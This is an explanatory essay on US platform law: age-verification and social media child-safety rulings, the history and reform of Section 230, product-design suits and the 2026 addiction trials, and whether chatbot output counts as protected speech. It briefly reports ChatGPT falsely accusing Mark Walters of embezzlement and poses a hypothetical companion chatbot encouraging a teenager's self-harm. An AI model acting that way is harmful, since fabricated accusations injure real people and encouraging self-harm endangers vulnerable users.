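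Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, blames the industry for staying out of that fight. In Techdirt's *Netchoice stories*, he writes that most internet companies did not want to be seen defending pornography sites, and that age-verification laws have since spread to other kinds of speech, as he predicted. But *Paxton* gives laws covering other speech limited legal help, because children have no First Amendment right to the material that Texas restricted, while most of what appears on social media is lawful for them to read. The lead opinion in the Ohio case cited *Paxton* in rejecting the state's request for rational-basis review.

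The three judges in the Ohio case disagreed about almost everything else. Judge Eric Clay, who wrote the lead opinion, accepted that curating a feed is protected expression. He applied strict scrutiny because the law exempted certain news sites and considered whether a site's subject matter appealed to children, but he still upheld the law. He thought Ohio's evidence was stronger than California's in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the violent video game case, in which California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link to harm. Ohio's evidence included the Surgeon General's warnings about depression and poor body image and an estimate that six platforms earned $11 billion a year from advertising to American minors.

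Clay also found the law narrow enough. NetChoice said that Ohio could instead teach parents about existing controls, the alternative that persuaded the judge in Virginia. Clay replied that parents cannot use the controls on a platform they do not know their child has joined. He treated a consent requirement as a modest burden aimed at children agreeing to one-sided contracts without supervision, and said he was not endorsing a state's power to censor information about American history or medical services.

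Judge Alice Batchelder supplied the second vote but did not decide whether the law satisfied the First Amendment. She thought NetChoice had not made the comparison that *Moody* requires. She also acknowledged that the research was mostly correlational and that some of it found small or negligible effects. Judge Kevin Ritz would have struck the law down under strict scrutiny, so only one of the three judges held that it met that test. In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (2026), the law professor Clay Calvert calls the ruling an unusual setback for NetChoice and argues for reversing it.

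The Florida ruling of October 14, 2026 may matter more, because all three judges joined it. Florida's 2024 law on children's accounts applies only to platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with at least one of several addictive features. The Eleventh Circuit held that this definition was probably content-neutral, so intermediate scrutiny applied and the law probably survived it, according to the Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026). Legislators elsewhere can copy that drafting and avoid the subject-matter exemptions that led courts to apply strict scrutiny in Virginia and Ohio.

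A day later the same court ruled against NetChoice in the Georgia case on procedural grounds, Reason reported. The judges wrote that they had learned the lesson about facial challenges "the hard way", because the Supreme Court had faulted their 2022 decision on Florida's moderation law. NetChoice could fix the procedural problem with better evidence.

The Supreme Court has sent mixed signals. In August 2025 it declined to block Mississippi's law, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was "likely unconstitutional" under existing precedent. He agreed with the refusal because NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favored it. In July 2026 the Court let Texas enforce, while lawsuits continue, a law requiring minors to get parental permission to download most apps, according to *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (Totenberg and Martin, 2026). Such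 an order does not decide whether a law is valid.

The rulings suggest that appeals judges have become less receptive to challenges to child-safety laws, particularly when a law targets product features or the challengers bring weak evidence. Judges still accept that a feed can be expression, and even in the Ohio and Florida cases the courts accepted that the First Amendment applied. NetChoice also won its appeals over the Texas and Tennessee laws in the summer of 2026, and trial judges still often grant its requests. No recent appeals ruling has allowed a state to tell a platform which political views to carry.

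### A shield against officials and a shield for business practices

The best argument for the right to make editorial choices is that governments could otherwise control those choices for political ends. Judge Hinkle found that the Florida governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks showed "rather clearly" that the state meant to curb what it saw as the platforms' liberal bias. If Florida could order platforms to carry more conservative posts, another state could order them to carry fewer, and either could favor its own candidates. The danger is not limited to one party. Maryland, a Democratic state, had a tax rule that forbade companies to tell their customers whom to blame for higher prices, and companies were the ones with a reason to sue.

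Civil liberties groups therefore often support the industry without sharing its commercial interests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Wikimedia Foundation and others joined the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2025), which backed the trade groups against Florida's law on children's accounts. State of Utah (2025) led a brief on the other side for 27 states and the District of Columbia. Many users may someday need the right that these states want to narrow, but the number of states also suggests that concern about children extends beyond a few legislatures.

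Critics say the newspaper comparison is too broad. *Tornillo* protected editors who had decided what to say about a candidate, whereas a ranking system may predict which video will keep a fourteen-year-old watching, and its designers may have no view about the video. Judge Clay observed that the personalized algorithms on which platforms base their claim to be editors are also among the features that seem to harm children. A company that relies on those algorithms to show that it is speaking therefore draws attention to what the state wants to regulate. Treating recommendations as a platform's own speech can also expose the platform to liability, as in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), where an appeals court did so and denied TikTok Section 230's protection.

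The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Amicus Brief* in *Moody* urged the Court to reject the Florida and Texas laws without giving the industry full immunity from regulation. Hinkle's approach would allow that. A state that wanted to change the political mix of a feed would still have to defend its law under the First Amendment, but a judge could give less weight to a feed that mostly serves to hold attention. The weakness of this approach is that judges would need to know how a ranking system works. In Batchelder's opinion, the Surgeon General's complaint that companies withhold data from researchers helps to explain why the evidence of harm is uncertain, and neither side in the Ohio case went through the discovery that might have produced more evidence.

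## Section 230 and lawsuits over product design

The companies that call their feeds editorial expression also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 provision that protects them from liability for what their users post. Congress could repeal it, but in everyday litigation it has protected online businesses better than the First Amendment because it ends lawsuits sooner. Since 2021, plaintiffs have increasingly gotten around it by suing over how a product works instead of what its users post.

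### Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy and the wording of the law

Libel law holds a newspaper responsible for a false and damaging statement it prints, even if someone else wrote it. A bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a book it sold was defamatory. Judge Paul Matey's partial dissent in the Third Circuit case *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) describes how courts applied this distinction to online services. In 1991 a federal judge in New York decided that the online service CompuServe resembled a library or bookshop, because it did not review what people posted on its forums.

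Prodigy, a rival service, marketed itself to families and screened messages for offensive content. When a user of its financial bulletin board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy for libel. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that this screening gave Prodigy "the same responsibilities as a newspaper". A service was therefore safer removing nothing, because removing some offensive posts could make it liable for any post it left up.

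Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a response about a month later. It became part of the Communications Decency Act, which was mainly meant to keep pornography away from children. The Supreme Court struck down the act's broad rules on indecent material in a 1997 case that did not concern Section 230.

The central provision bars courts from treating an online service, or a user of one, "as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. To be protected, a company must therefore show that the lawsuit would treat it as a publisher or speaker and that the information came from someone else. A second provision protects services that remove, in good faith, material they consider obscene, violent, harassing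 or otherwise objectionable. The law does not block federal prosecutions or intellectual property claims. The policy aims listed in *47 USCS § 230* include removing disincentives to develop filtering tools for parents, which closely matches the Prodigy problem.

### How Zeran widened the protection

The first federal appeals court to interpret the law read it much more broadly. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted ads on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack. The ads told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. EFF's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* recounts that he called AOL repeatedly over four days while he kept getting abusive calls. He sued AOL for taking too long to remove the messages. His lawyers argued that even if AOL was not a publisher, it was a distributor that knew about the libel.

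In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, rejected that argument. Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so the statute protects both. He also worried that if a complaint were enough to create liability, a service with millions of messages would find it safest to delete whatever anyone complained about, and people could silence their critics by sending notices.

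Other courts followed *Zeran*, so a service could leave up a post it knew was libelous without risking damages. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a critical commentary, objects that Wilkinson found a broad free-speech purpose in a provision that Congress wrote to encourage screening. That criticism is only partly fair, because Congress's findings in the same section praise the internet as a forum for diverse political discourse. The critics' argument about the word "publisher" is stronger. Matey notes that both of the early cases distinguished publishers from distributors, and he thinks Congress would not have abandoned the distinction without saying so. Justice Clarence Thomas raised similar doubts in 2020, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

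### The value of an early dismissal

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argued in *Why Section 230 Is Better Than the First Amendment* (2019) that the statute gives online services protection that the Constitution does not. The First Amendment leaves some libel unprotected, so a defendant may have to litigate whether a post was false, what the defendant knew and whether the post caused harm. Under Section 230, a judge can often dismiss the case after reading the complaint, since it usually shows that a user wrote the post. The company then avoids the expense of discovery and does not have to prove that the user told the truth.

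Engine, an advocacy group for startups, has estimated that a motion to dismiss costs between $15,000 and $80,000, while litigating through discovery can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Defenders of Section 230 also point to Veoh, a video site that Universal Music sued for copyright infringement, a claim the statute does not protect against. Veoh won in court but went bankrupt during the litigation. The case shows how litigation can harm a small company, but copyright damages are unusually large, and a copyright suit may frighten investors more than a libel suit would.

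In 2008 Judge Alex Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit warned that, without early protection from lawsuits, websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Mike Masnick quotes the phrase in Techdirt and argues that the mere threat of litigation leads sites to remove lawful posts.

Early dismissal also denies plaintiffs the chance to test their claims with evidence. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent hundreds of strangers to his home and workplace. Herrick complained to the company dozens of times, then sued, arguing that the app lacked basic safeguards against such abuse. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claims based on the fake profiles. The case ended before any court examined how Grindr handled complaints or what a safeguard would have cost.

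### How an immunity became a free-speech cause

EFF's *Section 230* (2025) argues that Congress gave services such as Yelp, Etsy and Reddit immunity because users' speech depends on them. The argument is that a website gains very little from any one post but could lose a great deal in a lawsuit over it, so without immunity it would delete any post it had doubts about. People who make this argument often describe a bill to narrow the immunity as a bill to censor users.

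The argument about incentives is strong, but the legal claim is overstated. Repealing Section 230 would not punish anyone for speaking, and the First Amendment would still limit what courts could do. In 1959, the Supreme Court held that a city could not convict a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without showing that the bookseller knew what was in it. A website would probably get some similar protection, though it might have to pay lawyers to establish how much.

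Congress considered the argument in a dispute over Backpage, a classified-advertising site that carried advertisements for prostitution. Three young women said that traffickers had advertised them there when they were minors. In 2016 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, held that Section 230 barred their suit against Backpage. A Senate investigation then found that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs that the person for sale was a child. Senators proposed an exception for sex trafficking, and the Internet Association, whose members included Google and Facebook, at first opposed it as a threat to lawful services. The association endorsed the bill in November 2017 after changes to the text, but civil liberties groups and sex workers continued to oppose it. The bill, known as FOSTA, passed the House by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2, with Wyden voting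 against it.

Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote, saying it could not risk the new liability. Sex workers said they had lost places to screen clients and warn each other. Federal agents seized Backpage under older laws before the president signed the bill. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal provision only once.

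Defenders of Section 230 had predicted that FOSTA would lead sites to remove lawful speech, and some sites did. But FOSTA created broadly worded new crimes of promoting or facilitating prostitution, so its effects are weaker evidence about a bill that would require only reasonable precautions. Large companies do not always resist new duties. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that big platforms should have to show they had systems for finding unlawful content before they could claim immunity. Facebook already had such systems, while a smaller rival would have had to build them.

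### The case for conditional immunity

The best-known reform proposal appears in *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), by law professor Danielle Citron and *Lawfare* editor Benjamin Wittes. They argued that courts had extended protection for "Good Samaritans", the term in the statute's heading for services that screen content, to sites that encouraged or ignored abuse. Some of these sites were built around intimate photographs posted without consent. Citron and Wittes proposed keeping immunity only for services that take reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses they know about.

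Citron and Wittes also disputed that immunity always favors speech. Harassment drives people offline, and its targets are disproportionately women and minorities. A rule that leaves abuse in place may therefore silence some speakers to protect others. Lakier similarly argues that protecting a network's owner can leave other people unheard.

Whether a company took reasonable steps is a question of fact. A plaintiff can allege that the steps were inadequate, and a judge may then have to order discovery to find out. The condition would take away much of what Goldman values, even for a company that behaved well. Citron and Wittes could answer that most businesses have a duty of reasonable care, and that courts dismiss weak negligence claims against them too. The disagreement is largely about how often judges would dismiss such claims against websites.

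Neither side can directly measure the harm it is concerned about. The best evidence of over-removal comes from copyright, where a service can lose its protection by ignoring a notice. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield (2016) found that nearly 30% of a large sample of takedown requests were of questionable validity. However, most of those requests came from automated systems, unlike the complaints a service would receive about libel or threats. The evidence of uncompensated harm consists mainly of cases such as Zeran's and Herrick's, because nobody counts the victims whose lawyers advised them not to sue.

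### Can a feed be both the platform's speech and someone else's?

Platforms told the Supreme Court in the *Moody* litigation that their feeds are their own expression, but when someone sues over a post, they say that the information came from a user. Justice Thomas complained in a 2024 dissent that the companies are "fully responsible for their websites when it results in constitutional protections" but disclaim responsibility when it could make them liable.

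Both positions can be correct. A newspaper editor expresses a judgment by choosing which letters to print, but the letter writers supply the words. Libel law traditionally holds the newspaper liable for those words, and Section 230 removes that liability online, including for a newspaper's own comment section. Congress used the word "publisher" because services such as Prodigy were making editorial choices, and it wanted them to keep doing so.

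Thomas's complaint is stronger as a point about fairness. Platforms have the editorial rights of a printed newspaper but few of its liabilities. Congress can give an industry that advantage, but the First Amendment does not require it to.

The Third Circuit took Thomas's side in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Nylah Anderson's mother sued after the ten-year-old died trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The mother alleged that TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge on Nylah's personalized page, and that the company knew the algorithm was showing it to children and that several had already died. The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, so the appeals judges had to assume that these allegations were true.

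Judge Patty Shwartz reversed in August 2024, eight weeks after *Moody*. She reasoned that Section 230 covers only information from someone else and that the Supreme Court had described curated feeds as platforms' own expressive products. She concluded that if a recommendation is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230. TikTok had made that conclusion easier to reach by conceding that the algorithm described in the complaint was indistinguishable from those in *Moody*.

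Shwartz limited the ruling to recommendations that users had not asked for. If Nylah had found the video by searching, she wrote, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's content. She also acknowledged that the decision might conflict with rulings in several other circuits.

Matey agreed that the lawsuit should proceed but disliked mixing constitutional and statutory ideas of speech. He would have restored the distinction that *Zeran* rejected. In his view, Section 230 protects TikTok for merely hosting the videos, but not for continuing to distribute them after it knew that they were killing children, or for recommending them to a child.

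Goldman attacked the decision in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (2024), writing that justice suffers when courts hold the wrong party liable. Even some people who welcomed the result were uneasy about the reasoning. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that wants platforms held accountable, wrote in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* that the judges should instead have interpreted the statute carefully. *Let the Algorithm Speak*, a post on the blog of the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, concluded that a platform that gains First Amendment protection now loses Section 230 protection, and vice versa.

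The most serious objection is that the ruling partly restores the Prodigy problem. *Moody* left open whether a feed is expressive if it only follows what users click on. A platform with no standards could therefore argue in the Third Circuit that its feed is not its own speech and that Section 230 still protects it. A platform that ranks posts by its own standards, perhaps to protect children, would find that argument harder to make. Matey's approach avoids this result because it depends on what the company knew. But it would bring back Wilkinson's worry that services will delete whatever anyone complains about.

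*Anderson* has not settled the question nationally. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a suit claiming that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the man who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. Shwartz also did not decide that TikTok was liable. Anderson's mother still had to prove her claims under state law, and TikTok can raise the First Amendment as a defense once a court treats a recommendation as the company's own speech.

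### Lemmon v. Snap and the product-design claim

Another group of plaintiffs avoided the argument over whose speech a feed is. Snapchat, a messaging app, had a filter that let users display their speed on a photo or video. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin drove at more than 100 miles an hour, used the filter and died when their car hit a tree. The parents who sued said that many users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles an hour, and that Snap, its maker, knew of earlier crashes.

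In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the case go ahead, holding that Section 230 did not apply even though the young men were using the app to make something they could send to friends. The parents were suing Snap as a manufacturer, which has a duty to design a reasonably safe product, and Snap could have met that duty by removing the filter without changing or removing anyone's messages. Snap had also created the dangerous feature itself.

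A product claim also helps a plaintiff answer a First Amendment defense. If a court sees a feature as a mechanism, as the judges in *Corley* saw the functional part of a DVD decryption program, it has less reason to treat liability as punishment for speech.

*Lemmon* was an easy case because the filter worked the same way whatever its users said. Endless feeds are harder because people scroll to see the posts. The company designed the feature, but it can argue that any harm comes from the posts. Plaintiffs reply that endless scroll and autoplay keep children online whatever the videos show.

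Courts have differed on which product-design claims Section 230 bars. In August 2025, according to Berg's *9th Circ. Partially Revives Child Porn Victims' Suit Against X* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that the law barred a claim that the social network X had knowingly benefited from sex trafficking, but it allowed claims that X had designed its abuse-reporting system badly. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits over social media addiction in California, held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds but not claims about weak parental controls or obstacles to deleting an account. The California state judge handling the parallel cases allowed claims over endless scrolling to proceed. In April 2026, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026), the Massachusetts high court allowed the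 state's case against Instagram because the alleged harm came from the platform's design and not from the content it published.

### The social media trials of 2026

The first of the California state cases reached a jury in Los Angeles early in 2026. The plaintiff, a young woman whom the court called Kaley, had used social media compulsively as a small child and blamed it for her depression and anxiety. AP's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) describes her case as a bellwether, a test trial that both sides use to gauge how juries react before negotiating over thousands of similar claims.

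On March 25 the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reported $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube the remaining $1.8 million. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) notes that the suit also alleged a failure to warn users of the risks. A company can address that claim by adding a warning, without changing its feed.

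Section 230 came up again in June, after the verdict, when Meta argued that the statute entitled it to a complete victory because Kaley was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Varona, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube soon did the same (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

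A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety, Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reported. State investigators had posed as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded. This was a consumer-protection case, and Section 230 offers a company less help when it is sued over its own false promises about safety. A New Mexico judge's $25 billion penalty against Meta in October came from a different case, about privacy and hate speech.

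One ruling in the federal lawsuits may matter more than any single verdict. Meta and TikTok had asked the Ninth Circuit to review Gonzalez Rogers's refusal to dismiss many of the claims. According to FindLaw's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, which reproduces the August 10 opinion, the judges dismissed the appeals without deciding whether Section 230 barred the claims. They held that the statute is a defense to liability and does not give a company a right to avoid trial. A company that loses a Section 230 argument before trial must therefore usually wait until the case is over to appeal. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen pointed out that Congress had written "immunity from suit" into another statute. Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reported that more than 3,000 lawsuits could now go forward.

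Masnick objected that the court had removed the part of the law that mattered. He cited Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230 and says that Congress added the words "No cause of action may be brought" to prevent litigation. Nguyen thought the phrase might simply cover suits for court orders as well as damages. Masnick is right that the ruling raises costs, but trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start. Companies in the Ninth Circuit have lost the ability to appeal immediately when a judge declines to do so. EPIC welcomed the result in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). The Massachusetts court had allowed Meta an immediate appeal four months earlier, so whether a company can appeal immediately now depends partly on where the plaintiff sues.

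Later that month Meta settled with the states during a federal trial in Oakland, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the company agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion, about a twelfth of its 2025 revenue. Meta also agreed to a "hard cap" on daily time limits for children, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and limits on "like" counts. Virginia's share was $353 million. Its attorney general, Jay Jones, was still defending the state's one-hour limit, which a federal judge had blocked in February. The settlement gave him a similar restriction on Meta while he could not enforce the statute against the industry.

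Settlements also ended the next test cases. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reported that the first school district chosen for trial had settled with all the companies, and that Meta settled with the second of two teenage plaintiffs on October 30, just after jury selection began in Los Angeles. Snap, the last defendant, settled with both teenagers on November 2, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. The settlements and one jury's verdict do not resolve the scientific dispute about cause and effect, which Judge Batchelder noted in the Ohio case. The appeals in Kaley's case may produce the first appellate decision on whether an endless feed falls outside Section 230.

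### Whether a chatbot's answer comes from "another"

Section 230 protects a company from liability for information that someone else provided, such as a stranger's web page shown in search results. A chatbot composes its answers, so the company that runs it has trouble showing that the information came from someone else. Wyden and Cox, who wrote the law, told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that they did not think it covered generative AI. Wyden said it was meant to protect the hosting and organizing of users' speech, not companies' own products. Cox said a service cannot claim immunity if it helped to create the content. In an oral argument that February, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing and arranging other people's material. None of these remarks binds a court, and judges give little weight to legislators' later views when they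 interpret a statute.

A language model can combine its sources into a statement that none of them made, just as a person who learned to write by reading newspapers can be the author of a new libel. This weakens the argument that Section 230 covers the model's output because the model learned everything it produces from text that other people wrote and writes only in response to a user's prompt.

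Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's maker probably depends on what the chatbot did. If a user pastes in a defamatory letter and asks for the spelling to be corrected, the accusation came from the user. A chatbot that quotes a news article word for word resembles a search engine. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit protected Google when a search excerpt ran a man's name together with a description of someone else's child-abuse case, because Google had only reproduced text from another site automatically. A summary that changes the article's meaning is harder to defend. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a company loses protection if it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction, the company's own system supplied the whole accusation.

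Early court decisions on chatbots give little guidance on Section 230. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge relied on libel law, and OpenAI had not built its defense on Section 230. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the maker of Character.AI argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech and did not invoke Section 230 at that stage. In 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest over scam advertisements that used his image, because it was unclear whether Meta's automated tools had helped create them.

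A company that claims a chatbot's output as its own expression would weaken any later claim that someone else produced it, at least where courts follow *Anderson*. It could try to avoid this conflict by arguing that the speech rights belong to users who want to read the answers. Plaintiffs can use *Lemmon* to argue that a companion chatbot lacked age checks or kept a distressed teenager talking, without asking the court to decide who wrote the words.

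### Bills to repeal the law or deny it to AI

Democrats have mostly criticized Section 230 for letting platforms leave harmful material up, and Republicans for letting them take conservative posts down. In December 2020 President Trump vetoed the annual defense bill partly because it did not repeal the law, and Congress overrode the veto.

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill to remove Section 230 immunity from claims involving generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a formal vote. The bill covered claims over a service's own "use or provision" of the technology, which might have reached further than chatbots. For example, a small forum that used an AI tool to summarize its users' posts might have lost its immunity in a lawsuit over a summary, even if the libel in it came from a user. A narrower bill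 could make a company responsible for what its own model generates, which is close to what Cox and Wyden think the law already does.

Other bills would change the law for everyone. A marked-up version of the statute from Sen. Warner's office would remove a service's protection for speech it accepted payment to make available. It would also require the company to prove that it qualified for the immunity, which would make early dismissal harder. In December 2025 Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, to give Congress and the companies time to negotiate a replacement. Durbin and Hawley also proposed that year to classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs, which would put the approach of *Lemmon* into federal law.

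Opponents of repeal have kept the free-speech argument and adapted it to the current administration. On its *Bad Internet Bills* campaign page, the digital-rights group Fight for the Future tells visitors that Congress wants to give Trump more power over "censorship and surveillance" and asks them to oppose any sunset of Section 230. The page listed more than 540,000 actions by late 2026. The group also urges Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law, so it does not oppose all regulation of technology companies.

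In November 2026, senators still hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defense bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

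## Whether chatbot output is protected speech

Section 230 gives a company little help when its own chatbot composed the harmful words, so the company may argue instead that the First Amendment protects those words as speech. That argument requires someone who holds the right to free speech, and a chatbot cannot hold it. In 1983 a federal appeals court refused to consider the free-speech rights of Blackie, a "talking" cat, because he was not a person.

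In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson accepted that AI programs have no constitutional rights but argued that their output deserves protection because of the rights of developers and users. A developer may be speaking through the program, and users have a right to read its output and to write with its help. The three authors thought users' rights probably mattered more than the developer's.

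Suppose a companion chatbot, an app that plays a friend or a romantic partner, encourages a depressed teenager to harm himself, and his parents sue the company. The parents would have to prove an ordinary claim such as negligence. If the First Amendment covers the chatbot's messages, the judge would also have to decide whether a court may hold the company liable for them.

### The user's right to receive information

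In the early 1960s, the US Post Office held back communist propaganda mailed from abroad until the addressee confirmed by postcard that he wanted it. Corliss Lamont challenged this requirement after the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review*, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). The justices relied on the reader's rights and did not consider whether the publisher in Beijing had any.

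*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, rests its main argument on rulings that protect the right to receive information. These include *Virginia Pharmacy*, on advertising drug prices, and a 1969 decision that let a man keep obscene films at home. Corbin Barthold reasons that the same right covers text from a chatbot, because its effect on the reader matters, regardless of its origin. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, Daniel Lyons argues that a government that blocks a chatbot's answer injures the person who asked, such as a patient with a question about a diagnosis or a tenant with one about her legal rights.

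A state could reply that users have a right only to whatever text remains after it regulates the company. Barthold answers with the 1959 bookseller case. If a bookseller were legally responsible for the contents of every book, he would stock fewer, and his customers would have less to read.

A more serious difficulty is that the propaganda in *Lamont* had human authors. Barthold concedes that the Supreme Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the other half of someone's right to speak. On that view, a reader has no right to receive a text that has no speaker. He points to other opinions, including *Sorrell*, that treat information as valuable in itself, but none concerned text without a human author.

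In the self-harm case, the company would be using the teenager's right to read the messages to defeat a lawsuit over what the messages did to him. The court in the Ohio social media case refused to let NetChoice assert minors' rights for a similar reason. The right to receive information is a stronger argument against a broad law. If a state banned chatbots from discussing suicide at all, a nurse, a novelist or a worried friend could fairly object to losing useful information.

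### The developer's editorial control

In *Moody*, the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about its main feed as expression. Barthold extends this reasoning to AI developers, who choose the training data, decide which answers to reward and set rules that make a model refuse some requests. He cites the reaction to Google's Gemini as evidence that the public already sees output as the developer's expression. In early 2024, Gemini generated images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and the company changed the system.

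In her *Moody* concurrence, Justice Barrett doubted that a decision left to an AI system expresses a human choice. Barthold thinks some human choice anywhere in the process is enough if the result is expressive, so courts should not look for one in each output. Jackson Pollock, for example, did not decide where every drop of paint would land, and nobody asks whether a newspaper editor ran an article on a hunch or as a favor.

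Lyons would drop the search for a human speaker altogether. He relies on *Brown*, the violent video game case, because players of those games shape the action and talk to characters that the computer controls. But people wrote those characters' lines, and nobody writes a language model's replies in advance.

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), law professor Peter Salib argues that a company trains its model to be able to say almost anything, including things the company has tried to stop it from saying, so the company isn't communicating any particular sentence the model produces.

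His objection is strongest in the self-harm case. A company that instructs its chatbot never to encourage self-harm did not choose to send a message encouraging it, and would be reluctant to tell a jury that it did. The editorial argument is stronger against a law that dictates what developers' models must say about an election or a war, because such a law would override choices the developers actually made.

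### The user's own speech

A person who has a chatbot draft a petition, corrects the draft and sends it to a newspaper has spoken, just as if she had used a word processor. At least one court has applied this idea to AI-made material. In 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign ad that used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice, and California then passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes. That October, a federal judge blocked most of the law, treating videos like Kohls's as political speech.

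Kohls chose to publish the video, so the judge did not have to decide who speaks when a model answers a private question. In the self-harm case, the teenager's own messages are his speech, but the encouragement came from the chatbot and was not something he wanted to tell anyone. The chatbot's reply might count as his speech if he had been writing a play and had asked for a scene in which one character urges another to despair. A judge would have to read the conversation to know whether he was asking for help with his own writing.

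### The case against coverage

Salib's argument is about communication, and other critics reach the same conclusion in different ways. Karl Manheim and Jeffrey Atik argued in a 2023 law review article that a generative model does not take part in communication and so cannot be a speaker. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison rely on intention in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025). They argue that a model calculates which words are likely to come next and means nothing by them, so its output is not speech, and people who read it are not listeners with a right to it. This argument does not depend on how well the model performs, so it would apply equally to a chatbot that gives excellent medical advice.

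They accept that some outputs may count as speech when a developer directs a model toward a distinct message. They don't think an ordinary safety filter is enough, because then any company could turn output into speech by adding one. This exception brings them closer to Barthold, who thinks developers already direct their models heavily. They and Barthold would still disagree about whether training a model to be honest and polite gives it a message.

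Both sides warn about what would follow if they lost. Atkinson and colleagues note that if output is speech, requiring a license before a model's release could be a prior restraint, and courts might apply strict scrutiny to a rule against bomb-making instructions. Manheim and Atik feared that companies would also escape product liability and privacy law. Barthold imagines that if output is not speech, a president could order every chatbot to agree that the 2020 election was stolen.

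The choice may be less stark than either warning suggests. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that a city could not single out disfavored messages, even within a category of speech it was free to ban. A judge who thought chatbot text was not speech might extend that rule to block the order Barthold imagines. If the First Amendment did cover chatbot text, people could still sue for fraud and libel, and Lyons himself says courts may regulate outputs if they apply the usual tests.

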